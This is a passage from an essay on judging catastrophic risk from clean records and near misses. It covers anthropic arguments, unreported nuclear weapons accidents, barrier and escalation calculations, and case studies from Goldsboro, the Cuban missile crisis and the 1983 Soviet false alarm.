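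The nuclear fine-tuning argument takes into account people who would survive a nuclear war. Its name comes from a debate in physics about why the constants of nature seem well suited to life. One answer is that there are many universes, most of them lifeless, and that we could only find ourselves in one that has life. Suppose there are many versions of Earth, that 95 percent of them have had a nuclear war by now, and that each war leaves 5 percent of the population alive. Out of every 100 Earths, the 5 that escaped war have 5 full populations between them, while the 95 that had a war have 4.75. Slightly more than half of all living people would then live on an Earth that has had no nuclear war, so we should not be surprised to be among them. Defenders of the argument conclude that our clean record doesn't show that the risk was low.

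On these numbers, though, the record is still some evidence of lower risk. Practically everyone alive would have a clean record if only 1 percent of Earths had had a war, compared with about half if 95 percent had. The likelihood ratio in favor of the lower risk is therefore about 2 to 1, rather than the roughly 20 to 1 it would be without the correction. If half the population survived each war, the corrected ratio would be about 10 to 1. The correction also requires that many Earths exist and that we compare ourselves only with people alive today. The second requirement is close to the rule that the commenters on Thomas's paper thought nobody had defended.

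The argument appeals partly because it seems to solve a puzzle about close calls. *nuclear war anthropics* quotes the podcast host Julia Galef, who said she would have given many of them about a 25 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. But there were so many that the absence of a war began to look very surprising. A believer in nuclear fine-tuning can keep the high probabilities and explain the absence of war by selection. Galef instead began to doubt her ability to assign the probabilities, which is a simpler explanation because it doesn't require other Earths.

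Selection also leaves much of the history we observe unexplained. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* points out that even if our existence explained why there was no third world war, we would still have to explain why the first two happened. The accidental detonation of a single nuclear bomb would leave almost all of humanity alive, so a shortage of observers can't explain why none has occurred. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* adds that if survivors of a nuclear war eventually rebuilt, people in a world prone to such wars should expect to find one in their past.

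For reactor accidents the effect is practically zero, because plenty of people survive to record and investigate them, as they did after Chernobyl and Fukushima. Calculations from runs of zero accidents therefore need no correction for a lack of survivors in the case of reactors, and at most a modest one for nuclear war.

### Near misses that go unreported

A near miss with nuclear weapons can easily escape notice, although a nuclear war could not. The US Defense Department lists 32 "Broken Arrows", its term for serious accidents with American nuclear weapons, between 1950 and 1980. The journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote a history of such accidents, disputes this count in Drollette (2023), *Interview with Eric Schlosser*. He used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a Defense Department document that listed about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967. Many were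 trivial, but he considered some more dangerous than events on the official list.

The official list omits an accident in January 1961 at Lakenheath, an American air base in England. A fighter plane dropped its fuel tanks on the runway by mistake, and fire engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the plane before firefighters put the fire out. Schlosser says the American and British governments both denied that the accident happened. By his count, 16 of the 32 accidents on the list could not have caused a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear material in it. Under the official definition, a lightning strike on a nuclear missile would not count as a Broken Arrow, though Schlosser thinks it more likely to set off a nuclear explosion than dropping a bomb without a nuclear core into the sea.

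Other mishaps never reached any list. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Schlosser that on a visit to a NATO base in 1960 he watched a crew unload an atomic bomb from a plane and pull out its arming wires, which started the arming sequence. Schlosser says that crews rarely wrote such mistakes down, so nobody can say how many there were. If Perrow was right that small failures can combine in ways that operators don't understand, the people present may also sometimes have come close to an accident without knowing it.

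Sagan wrote that the close calls he found were probably "just the tip of the iceberg", because the evidence was so hard to find. Other countries' records are even harder to examine. In one list of ten known close calls that might have led to nuclear war, six mainly involved the United States, three mainly involved the Soviet Union or Russia, and one involved both. The list included none from China, France, Britain, Israel, India, Pakistan or North Korea. The two largest arsenals should account for most of the cases, but it would be surprising if the other seven countries had never had one. The United States also tends to declassify documents after 25 years, and most of the others are less open. Comparing countries by their known close calls would therefore make the United States look worse for being more open.

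The effect of missing cases on an estimate of risk depends on how one makes the estimate. Suppose an engineer has studied the design of the bombs and believes that 1 serious accident in 1,000 would end in a nuclear detonation. With 32 accidents, the chance of at least one detonation was about 3 percent. If there were really 320, the chance was about 27 percent, and avoiding a detonation took far more luck. An engineer who counted only the 32 would therefore underestimate how dangerous the past was.

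An analyst who knows nothing about the design and relies only on the record would make the opposite error about each accident. By the usual 5 percent standard, 32 accidents without a detonation only rule out a chance of detonation above about 9 percent per accident. With 320 accidents, the limit falls below 1 percent, so an analyst who knew about the hidden accidents could conclude that the barriers were more reliable than the record alone could establish. But there would also be ten times as many accidents, so the upper limit on the total risk would hardly change, because it depends on the absence of any detonation, which secrecy did not affect.

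This reasoning assumes that each accident was a real test of the barriers. If Schlosser is right that half of the official accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, only 16 were real tests, and they rule out only a chance of escalation above about 17 percent per accident. Counting harmless events therefore makes the barriers look better tested than they were.

Secrecy can also make an organization less skilled. Schlosser credits the absence of an accidental detonation partly to the weapons' designers and military discipline, and partly to "sheer luck". But Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, two leading safety engineers at Sandia, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had never seen the list of about 1,000 incidents until he showed it to them. Many of the accidents were new to them, so they had been trying to make the weapons safer without knowing some of what had already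 gone wrong.

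## What does a near miss add to the evidence?

Near misses happen much more often than catastrophes, so they can add evidence where accidents are too rare to provide much. *LAO Concept Note 1* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2022) warns that an organization that learns only from rare events will rarely learn anything. But it is often unclear what a near miss teaches. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) considers a pilot who narrowly avoids a collision. An airline could take this as evidence of danger, because two aircraft got onto a collision course, or as evidence that the system can cope with danger, because the pilot avoided the crash.

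The same difficulty arises with counts that Georgetown University published from a study of near collisions at American airports. Atlanta had 21 in about 253,000 encounters between aircraft, Minneapolis–St. Paul had 6 in about 65,000, and Memphis had 5 in about 16,000. The researchers wondered whether Atlanta was at greater risk of a future collision or was just more skillful at having aircraft close together. Atlanta's total was high mainly because it had so much traffic. Its rate was about 1 in 12,000 encounters, slightly lower than Minneapolis's, while the rate at Memphis was about 1 in 3,300. The question therefore fits Memphis better, but the higher rate there doesn't show whether controllers were heading for a collision or were good at resolving tight situations.

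Organizations prefer the second reading. In NATS's *When is a near miss not a near miss?* (2016), a former controller at Britain's main air traffic control company plays down newspaper stories about passengers moments from disaster. Almost 11 million flights had passed through British airspace in five years, with only two risk-bearing incidents for which NATS was responsible, and both ended safely. That is an impressively low rate of serious mistakes by NATS, but it doesn't show how close those two incidents came to a collision, and it leaves out incidents that were somebody else's fault.

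### Definitions that decide the answer

Some definitions of a near miss already assume an answer to whether it was luck. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that engineers have long assumed that only chance separates a near accident from an accident, an idea she traces to a 1931 book on industrial safety by H. W. Heinrich. Under that definition, every near miss counts as luck, even if the organization's barriers stopped the failure as designed. An organization could also call the same events "successful recoveries" and count them as evidence of its skill. According to *Interpreting near misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, people can see the same near miss as good prevention or as dumb luck, depending on what information they receive about it.

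It is better to count an event as a near miss regardless of what kept it from becoming an accident. We can then ask, for each event, whether the thing that prevented the accident was likely to work and whether the organization had put it there.

Definitions can also hide near misses. Tamuz describes two aircraft that nearly collided over La Guardia Airport in New York. The controllers did not report the incident because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. In other cases, when two aircraft came too close, the incident was classed as an "operational error" if the controller was to blame and a "pilot deviation" if the pilot was. Officials analyzed the two kinds separately and stored them in different databases, which made it harder to notice a common cause.

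Even a consistent definition of a near miss doesn't guarantee a reliable count. Pilots who report a possible violation to NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation receive limited immunity from punishment, and some file brief reports that seem intended only to protect themselves. Tamuz therefore warns that a rise or fall in the number of reports is not a reliable sign of a change in safety. Automatic surveillance of flight paths gives better counts but is less useful for finding out why two aircraft came close. An analyst needs reliable counts to estimate how often things go wrong, and explanations of what happened to estimate how badly they might have ended.

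### Failures and barriers

A simple model separates how often failures occur from how likely they are to become catastrophes. After something fails, each remaining barrier either stops the failure or lets it through, and a catastrophe occurs if every barrier lets it through. In a near miss, at least one thing went wrong and at least one barrier held, counting helpful accidents of time and place as barriers. The annual risk of catastrophe is the number of such failures per year multiplied by the escalation probability, the chance that one of them gets past every remaining barrier.

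In this model, a clean record isn't enough to distinguish the careful driver on the busy mountain road from the reckless driver on the empty plain, but we can use near misses to do so by counting how often each driver loses control of the car.

| Driver | Chance of losing control per trip | Chance that a loss of control ends in a crash | Chance of a crash per trip | Expected losses of control in 1,000 trips |
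|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, busy road | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 |
| Reckless, busy road | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 |
| Reckless, empty road | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

A driver who has lost control twice in 1,000 trips and never crashed is almost certainly not the careful one, because a reckless driver is about 350 times as likely to lose control twice. It is harder to tell which road the reckless driver was on. The probability that both losses of control would end harmlessly is 99 percent on the empty road and 56 percent on the busy one, a likelihood ratio of less than two to one. A few near misses can therefore be strong evidence that an organization often lets things go wrong, but they may not show whether it was lucky or the hazard was mild.

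The model also explains why a near collision can be evidence of either danger or safety. Suppose an analyst knows that 5 percent of failures of a certain kind end in catastrophe, but not whether they happen once in five years or once in fifty. A near miss in the first year is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it is strong evidence of danger. Suppose another analyst knows how often failures happen, but not whether the remaining barriers let through 1 percent or 50 percent of them. A failure is about twice as likely to end harmlessly with the better barriers, so for this analyst the near miss is evidence of safety.

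An analyst who knows neither the failure rate nor the reliability of the barriers has to weigh both effects. If all four combinations seem equally likely initially, the expected risk of catastrophe is 2.8 percent a year. A near miss in the first year raises it to 3.2 percent, and a year in which nothing fails lowers it to 2.6 percent. On these numbers, a near miss is slightly alarming overall, because the evidence that failures are frequent outweighs the evidence that the barriers work.

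A near miss can also be good news about one part of an organization and bad news about another. At one hospital that Tamuz studied, pharmacists caught doctors' prescribing errors by calling to check, and carefully recorded the errors they prevented. But the pharmacy did not pass these records on to the doctors or the people who trained them. The pharmacists were good at catching errors, but the hospital missed a chance to reduce the number that reached them. The Flight Safety Foundation, drawing on March's work, suggests treating one historical event as a collection of many smaller ones, which would help reveal such differences.

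### How close can ten near misses have been?

The number of catastrophes we should have expected from a list of near misses is the sum of their escalation probabilities, so a near miss with a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe adds 0.1. If the incidents were independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each. The results for ten near misses are as follows.

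| Escalation probability of each near miss | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10% | 1 | 35% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 6% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |

(A nuclear war might well end the series, so nobody would see two and a half of them. The sum is still a useful measure of how much danger there was.)

A clean record limits how dangerous the near misses could plausibly have been. If there were ten, each with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them was only about 6 percent. That could have happened, but the estimates are more likely too high. By the usual 5 percent standard, ten survivals rule out an average chance of catastrophe above about 26 percent. This limit holds even if some incidents were much more dangerous than others, because unequal risks with the same average make survival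 slightly less likely.

Below that limit, the record is not much help. If each of the ten incidents had a 1 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all was 90 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it was about 35 percent, and the survivors were lucky. Survival is only 2.6 times as likely at the lower risk, so telling which risk is closer to the truth requires examining the incidents themselves.

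The calculation also depends on what a person means by "25 percent". It might mean that a quarter of such incidents would end in catastrophe, or it might express uncertainty about a barrier that all ten incidents share, such as a rule that two people must agree before anyone can act. Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that this barrier fails 1 percent of the time or 49 percent of the time. The average is still 25 percent, but the chance of surviving all ten incidents is now about 45 percent, because the more reliable barrier would almost always stop all ten. After ten survivals, the analyst should be more than 99 percent sure that the barrier is the reliable one. This might partly resolve Julia Galef's puzzle about the many close calls of the Cold War, but how much it does so depends on whether the same barrier stopped all of them.

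### What makes a disaster close?

Nobody can observe an escalation probability, so people usually judge it by imagining how history might have gone differently. In a class that Edge (2015) published, the psychologist Philip Tetlock credits Daniel Kahneman with the term "close-call counterfactual" for something that almost happened. His example is the film *Sliding Doors*, in which a woman's life takes one of two courses depending on whether she catches a subway train.

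The most intuitive measure of how close an event came to happening is how small a change would have brought it about, but this can be a very poor guide to its probability. A lottery ticket that matches all but one digit of the winning six-digit number needed only a tiny change to win, yet its chance of winning was one in a million, the same as that of a ticket with no digit right. The explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant happened on a Saturday, when most employees were away. If they were there for about 40 of the week's 168 hours, an explosion at a random time had a 24 percent chance of happening while they were at work. That would also have taken only a small change, but it was 240,000 times as probable as the lottery win.

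Philosophers have a similar dispute about risk. They often describe alternatives as possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been, and call a world close if it closely resembles the actual one. On one popular account, an event is riskier the closer the nearest world in which it happens. A round of Russian roulette is then very risky, even though the chance of being shot is only 1 in 6, because the world in which the player is shot is so similar to ours. But on this account a gun with 6,000 chambers and one bullet would seem just as risky, if in both cases the loaded chamber was next to the one that came up.

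Hirvelä objects in *Metaphysics of risk and luck* that the account also implies risks never add up. On this account, the nearest world in which at least one of ten disasters happens is the nearest world for whichever disaster came closest, so ten near misses would be no riskier than the worst of them. But if each near miss had a 10 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe was more likely than not. Hirvelä is right that small risks can add up to big ones, so what a list of near misses proves depends on how probable the change that would have caused each disaster was, as well as how small.

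In 1990, Kahneman and the psychologist Carol Varey studied what people mean when they say that something almost happened. They distinguished two estimates of an outcome's probability, one based on what was known before the episode began and the other on cues during it. People say "almost" when the cues during the episode pointed strongly to the outcome. For example, they would say that a horse almost won if it was gaining fast at the finish, even if everyone had expected it to lose, but they wouldn't say so of a favorite that ran badly from the start.

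Those cues are real information, but they can lead to double counting. Suppose a system has three independent barriers, each of which lets through 1 failure in 10. Out of 1,000 failures, about 100 will get past one barrier, 10 past two, and 1 past all three. We can count all 1,000 incidents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, or only the 10 that reached the last barrier, each with a 1 in 10 chance. Either way, we should expect one catastrophe. But someone who remembers how frightening it was when only one barrier remained, and applies the 1 in 10 chance to all 1,000 incidents, will expect 100.

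The number of barriers left in a near miss matters, and the official count can be too high. NASA's reporting system received accounts from skilled pilots who had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind a Boeing 757 while following at the prescribed distance. That distance was supposed to be a barrier, but it had not protected them, and only their own skill was left. Tamuz reports that the warning never reached the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, who took no corrective action until wake turbulence had been blamed for several accidents. The pessimistic reading of these near misses was correct, and the details of the pilots' reports contained the evidence for it.

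Butler and Finelli's warning about multiplying failure rates applies here too. If a single cause, such as a power cut, disables all three barriers in the earlier example 1 time in 50, the escalation probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 48. A near miss is often a reason to suspect such a cause, because whatever defeated the first barrier may have weakened the others. Engineers sometimes design against shared causes. One of the big detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, has a safety system that can shut down equipment without relying on the detector's routine controls (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*).

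A false alarm that fools an officer can lead to nuclear war only if the officer's superiors also believe it and then decide to attack. If the officer had a 50 percent chance of believing the alarm, and the rest would have followed 2 percent of the time, the probability of escalation was 1 percent. People who tell such stories tend to leave out the later steps because the officer's part is more dramatic. Thomas Schelling's argument that wars result from decisions is in effect a claim that those steps are unlikely. The opposite mistake is to assume that later events would have gone as they did in reality even if the officer had believed the alarm, since frightened people might have made further errors.

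An estimate of how close a disaster came doesn't settle who deserves credit for avoiding it. Church and Hartman, in *Luck*, summarize several rival theories of luck. For Nicholas Rescher, a lucky event is improbable and matters to the person concerned. For Wayne Riggs, an event that someone skillfully and intentionally brought about is not luck. Suppose a pilot recovers from a spin that would have killed nine pilots out of ten. The recovery may well be lucky on Rescher's theory, but not on Riggs's. The pilot surely deserves praise. But an airline that wants to know whether its passengers are safe should ask how the next pilot will do, and if that pilot would have only a 1 in 10 chance of recovering, the airline was lucky to have had this one flying.

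### Experts judge close calls by their theories

Prior opinions can easily influence these judgments. In 1998 Tetlock published two studies of how professional observers of world politics react to close-call counterfactuals. In the study of moments when history might have taken a different course, experts tended to deny that it nearly had if admitting this would have undermined their preferred explanation of the past. An expert who believes that nuclear deterrence is robust, for example, has a motive to deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in war.

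In the other study, experts whose forecasts had failed tended to accept that the outcome they predicted had almost occurred. Tetlock called this defense "I was almost right" and its counterpart "I was not almost wrong". Both defenses were stronger among experts who scored high on a measure of need for closure and simplicity.

Judging a close call by one's theory is sometimes reasonable. Someone with good independent evidence that leaders are reluctant to start a nuclear war should give a false alarm a low probability of escalating, just as a doctor who knows that a disease is rare should doubt a positive test. But it is a mistake to count the same belief twice. An expert who calls an incident harmless because deterrence works can't then cite that incident as evidence that deterrence works. Likewise, a pessimist who gives each incident a high probability because the system is dangerous can't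 cite the sum of those probabilities as proof of danger. Tetlock's pair of studies also suggests that people apply different standards depending on which conclusion they need. A useful check is to ask whether one would rate an incident as equally close if it supported the other side.

### Counting disasters that did not happen

Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, has tried to make this kind of imagination more systematic. In his counterfactual risk analysis, an analyst takes a past event, even one that did little damage, and looks for ways it could have gone worse. Psychologists call such thoughts downward counterfactuals. For example, a storm might have hit a city, or a failure might have happened at rush hour. The analyst then estimates how probable each version was and how much harm it would have done, treating what actually happened as one of many outcomes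 the same conditions could have produced.

Adding up the probabilities that each near miss would have become a disaster can reveal far more about a short record than counting disasters. Suppose a company has had no disasters in 20 years but three near misses, with escalation probabilities of 5, 10 and 20 percent. The expected number of disasters over that period is 0.35, or an annual rate of about 1 in 57. The clean record alone would rule out only an annual risk above about 14 percent. March and colleagues had already discussed how organizations learn from events that nearly happened or might have happened, and American nuclear regulators run a program that takes a similar approach to serious near accidents at reactors.

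But the estimate of 1 in 57 is only as reliable as the three probabilities behind it, and imagining how events could have gone worse can inflate them. In a 2001 study, Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to consider in detail how the Cuban missile crisis could have ended more violently. The experts gave a more violent ending a higher total probability when it was broken down into specific scenarios. An analyst whose job is to search for worse outcomes is constantly exposed to the same bias.

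Searching only for worse outcomes also biases the estimate if some disasters did occur. Suppose ten incidents each had a 10 percent chance of ending in a plane crash, and one of them did. The expected number of crashes was one. An analyst who counts the real crash in full and adds a tenth for each of the nine near misses gets 1.9, almost twice the right answer. To correct this, the analyst has to count the crash as a tenth too, which is hard to do when people have died in it. The problem doesn't arise for nuclear war since 1949, because there has been no disaster to discount, but it does for airlines and reactors.

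The search also can't go beyond what the analyst knows to be possible. On 19 September 2008, during tests at the Large Hadron Collider, an electrical fault caused an arc that badly damaged the machine and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov recounts that an earlier risk analysis had included a "maximum credible incident", the worst release considered realistic. The actual flow of helium was substantially greater. Anyone who had used that analysis to judge how bad an earlier fault could have been would have underestimated the worst possible outcome.

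## Was accidental nuclear war avoided by good organization or by luck?

Historians know of dozens of occasions when a nuclear weapon might have exploded by accident or a war might have started by mistake. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London research institute Chatham House, examined 13 cases of near nuclear use and concluded that the world had been lucky. *“On the Brink”—Really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reviewed several dozen alleged crises and technical incidents and concluded that luck was not the reason nuclear war was avoided. The two studies disagree more about how the incidents might have ended than about what happened.

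*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) distinguishes incidents that could have started a chain of decisions leading to nuclear war from those that could have set off a bomb. Podvig thinks that in most cases such an explosion would probably not have led to war. The best-known American accident is of the second kind.

### The Goldsboro crash

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs went into a spin and broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Both bombs fell free, and one began the steps that lead to detonation. It had four safety switches. According to Elise Rowan's chapter in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), the breakup of the aircraft disabled two, a third broke in the crash, and the fourth prevented a nuclear explosion.

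Engineers install four switches so that one can hold when three fail, so the accident can be read as a success for the design. Katzenstein allows that it may partly confirm high-reliability theory, but adds that the switch that held failed more than twenty times in the next twenty years. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often the switch was tested. Twenty failures in 20,000 tests would make it a good barrier, but twenty in 200 would mean that it failed one time in ten. The other switches are more clearly worrying because a single cause, the breakup of the aircraft, disabled two of them at once. Multiplying four separate failure rates could not have revealed that risk.

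Lewis and colleagues cite a 1955 Army study that put the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb going off by accident in the United States at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the acceptable chance for the less powerful atomic bombs at 1 in 125. At a risk of 1 in 125 a year, the chance of going 25 years without an accidental atomic explosion would be 82 percent. A clean record over that period therefore can't show that the military was any safer than that standard, which most people would find alarming.

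A comparison with the Soviet Union is better evidence about skill. The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air for years after Goldsboro. In January 1968, one carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire over Greenland after the co-pilot turned up the cabin heater. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed into the ice. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. The United States gave up the flights only after this and other crashes. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board, and for years the Soviet Union also stored warheads apart from its missiles. Those precautions removed most of the opportunities for such accidents, whereas the American practice relied on switches surviving a crash. The Americans had a safer option and took years to choose it, which makes it hard to credit their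 clean record mainly to good organization.

### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began when American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles under construction in Cuba, and it lasted 13 days. Scott Sagan opens *The Limits of Safety* with an incident on 25 October, during the crisis. A guard at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and sounded the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, signalling that nuclear war had begun. Pilots started down the runway in their planes, but an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

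Two days later an American U-2, a high-altitude plane collecting radioactive samples from Soviet nuclear tests, strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters chased it for about 300 miles. The American fighters that took off from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The navigation had failed, and so had whatever should have kept a routine flight away from the Soviet border at such a moment. Neither side's pilots fired, and the U-2 got home. The incident could have led to war only if someone had fired and leaders in Washington or Moscow had then taken the shooting for the start of an attack.

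We have some evidence about that second step, because Soviet forces in Cuba shot down another U-2 on the same day. Rowan notes that the central leadership in Moscow and Havana had not ordered it. An unauthorized act of war thus took place at the height of the crisis, and Kennedy chose not to strike back. This is only one case, but it supports the view that leaders could respond to such an incident without going to war. It also supports Sagan's complaint that they didn't control their own forces.

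The third incident that day involved B-59, a Soviet submarine. American warships had hunted it for days and dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. There are conflicting accounts of what happened on board. Baum and colleagues set out two of them:

- In a Russian account published in 2002, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch.
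- In a 2007 account by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky down, but Savitsky never reached the point of wanting to fire and the submarine was never close to doing so.

Katzenstein gives a different version, in which the submarine had already surfaced and American planes were dropping flares and firing tracer bullets around it. An officer who thought the submarine was under attack ordered a dive and had the torpedo readied. Arkhipov happened to stay on the bridge a little longer and read an apologetic signal from an American ship.

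These accounts imply very different risks. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman considers a 25 percent chance of firing not unreasonable if the first account is correct, because one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. If Savranskaya is right, the chance may have been 1 percent or less. If Katzenstein is right, the chance depended a good deal on how quickly one man climbed down a ladder.

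Whichever account is correct, the nuclear torpedo on B-59 had fewer barriers to its use than almost any other Soviet nuclear weapon. Podvig explains that specialist units kept most warheads in storage and released them only on orders from above, but naval torpedoes passed into the crew's custody once they were on the ship. Soviet weapons did not yet have devices that physically blocked their use without a code, so control of the torpedo at sea depended on the judgment of a few exhausted men.

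### Alarms without an attack

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Somebody had loaded a training tape, and the system treated it as real. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. Both times, officers checked the warning against data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert. The organization had provided more than one source of information and trained people to compare them, so it deserves credit for this safeguard. Most people agree that the check worked but disagree about how likely it was to fail, especially if the alarm had come during a crisis.

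A simulation had also been mistaken for an attack 17 years before the 1979 error. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey told the national command post that a missile from Cuba was about to hit the Tampa area. A test tape simulating such a launch was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Another facility should have warned the operators about the satellite, but it had switched to other work because of the crisis. An organization that learned well from its mistakes would have made it very hard for test data to reach a live warning display by 1979.

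The most famous false alarm happened on the Soviet side, on the night of 26 September 1983. Relations were very tense because less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people (Kalanyos, 2025, *What Luck Has to Do With It*). At a command center outside Moscow, the early-warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more, all at its highest level of reliability. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false because he knew the system was unreliable, ground radar had found nothing, and five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles. Petrov later called his decision a "50–50" guess.

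Katzenstein writes that Petrov broke his instructions by not reporting the launches. Podvig writes that Petrov recognized the alarm as false and reported that assessment to the higher command center. If Podvig is right, Petrov was doing his job, which makes it harder to credit the outcome to disobedience.

What would have happened if Petrov had reported a real attack is even more important. As Podvig reconstructs the Soviet procedure, several things had to happen before a launch:

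1. The alarm went to the General Staff, the central military command, probably after other command centers had evaluated it.
2. The General Staff's duty officer set up a conference call with the country's leaders, who probably had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command. In peacetime the system was physically unable to pass on a launch order, and this command enabled it to do so. It launched nothing.
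4. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, which normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide not to.

A false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds could have passed the first three steps, but there would have been no nuclear explosion in the Soviet Union to confirm it. For a war to start, the leaders would have had to abandon their own procedure and fire on the warning alone. Podvig says this was technically possible but extremely risky. He concedes that documents on Soviet accidents hardly exist and that most of what we know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Still, his account should lower any estimate of how close the world came to war that night.

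It isn't obvious whether this barrier reflects skill. Soviet planners considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, which could reflect good organization, but they also had practical reasons. In the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so the Soviet Union could wait and still retaliate. Its radars also could not detect an attack early enough to leave time for a decision. The United States had radars closer to its enemy and satellites overhead, which gave it several minutes to at least consider launching before anything landed. The Soviet Union's worse warning equipment may therefore have made it less likely to start a war by accident.

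The same procedure also makes a later scare look less dramatic. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the "nuclear briefcase". In the Soviet system, the briefcase was a terminal for sending the preliminary command, and further steps came after that, although many accounts treat its delivery to Yeltsin as the moment before a launch.

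### The case for luck

Sagan found plenty of evidence for both high-reliability theory and normal accident theory. According to Katzenstein, he favored normal accident theory because the organizations actively resisted learning from their mistakes. The repeated trouble with test tapes fits that reading. So does a story Katzenstein tells about the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. In 1962 the president ordered more secure controls on it, yet for almost twenty years its launch code was eight zeros. If the story is true, an organization had in effect removed a barrier it had been given, while still benefiting from the impression that the barrier was there.

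Lewis and colleagues attribute the luck to individuals' judgment. They argue that nuclear deterrence does not by itself explain why there was no war, because on several occasions people on the spot "saved the day", often by disobeying their instructions. So far these judgments have leaned toward caution, and the researchers ask how long that can last and whether it would hold in every nuclear-armed country. They acknowledge that their 13 cases are not a full set, that many are poorly documented, and that other interpretations are possible. They also excluded some crises, such as Berlin in 1961, because misjudgment did not seem to have driven them, so their sample will naturally make human judgment look important.

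Benoît Pelopidas, one of the report's co-authors, went further in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), arguing that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear crises is itself a danger. He then set out to give the first proper definition of nuclear luck in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020). Kalanyos, who builds on this work, describes nuclear luck as the idea that organizational methods and safety procedures do not fully explain why a nuclear strike was avoided, and that uncontrollable and unpredictable factors account for the rest.

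Pelopidas also accuses scholars of a bias toward survival. He argues that generals and politicians have long said luck played a part, but academics leave it out of their theories. Kalanyos gives examples of writers who acknowledge luck and then leave it out of their explanations. Sagan credits luck with some role in the Cuban crisis, then says he doesn't want to overstate it. Alan Phillips, another writer on nuclear accidents, says luck may have saved us, then treats it as a probability. Thomas Schelling wrote a famous chapter on threats that leave "something to chance", but by Katzenstein's count his book uses the word "risk" 102 times and "luck" once.

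The charge is fair against anyone who treats the absence of war as proof of control, but less fair against those who use probabilities. Pelopidas counts whatever lies outside control as luck, but something can be outside anyone's control and still be very likely. If a Soviet general secretary would almost never have started a war over a warning of five missiles, the danger in 1983 was small, even though peace did not depend much on the warning system. Anyone arguing for luck therefore has to show both that procedures didn't save us and that disaster was reasonably probable. The second claim involves probability whether or not anyone can estimate it well.

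Katzenstein shares Pelopidas's distrust of numbers, and argues that the crisis involved uncertainty that nobody could calculate. In his account, Kennedy, unlike several of his advisers, believed that he might lose control of events, so he acted cautiously and played for time. Both he and Khrushchev came to treat accidental war as a shared threat. If that's right, the prudence that the optimists admire came partly from distrust of the system. Leaders who conclude from the clean record that nuclear forces are safe may be less careful in the next crisis.

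### The case for prudence

Tertrais draws the opposite lesson from the alleged close calls. He argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, responsible, prudent and careful, and that none of the technical incidents came very close to nuclear war, while some were very far from it. If he is right, the long list of incidents is reassuring, because it shows that caution prevailed repeatedly under very different conditions. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also skeptical of nuclear alarm and suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

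The details of the false alarms support this position better than most popular accounts suggest. Checks against other sensors showed that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false. The 1983 alarm could not have led to a launch unless several more people had accepted it and a requirement for physical evidence had been met. In quiet times, leaders also have a strong reason to doubt any warning, since an enemy is unlikely to attack without cause. Schelling's argument that wars result from decisions is strongest here.

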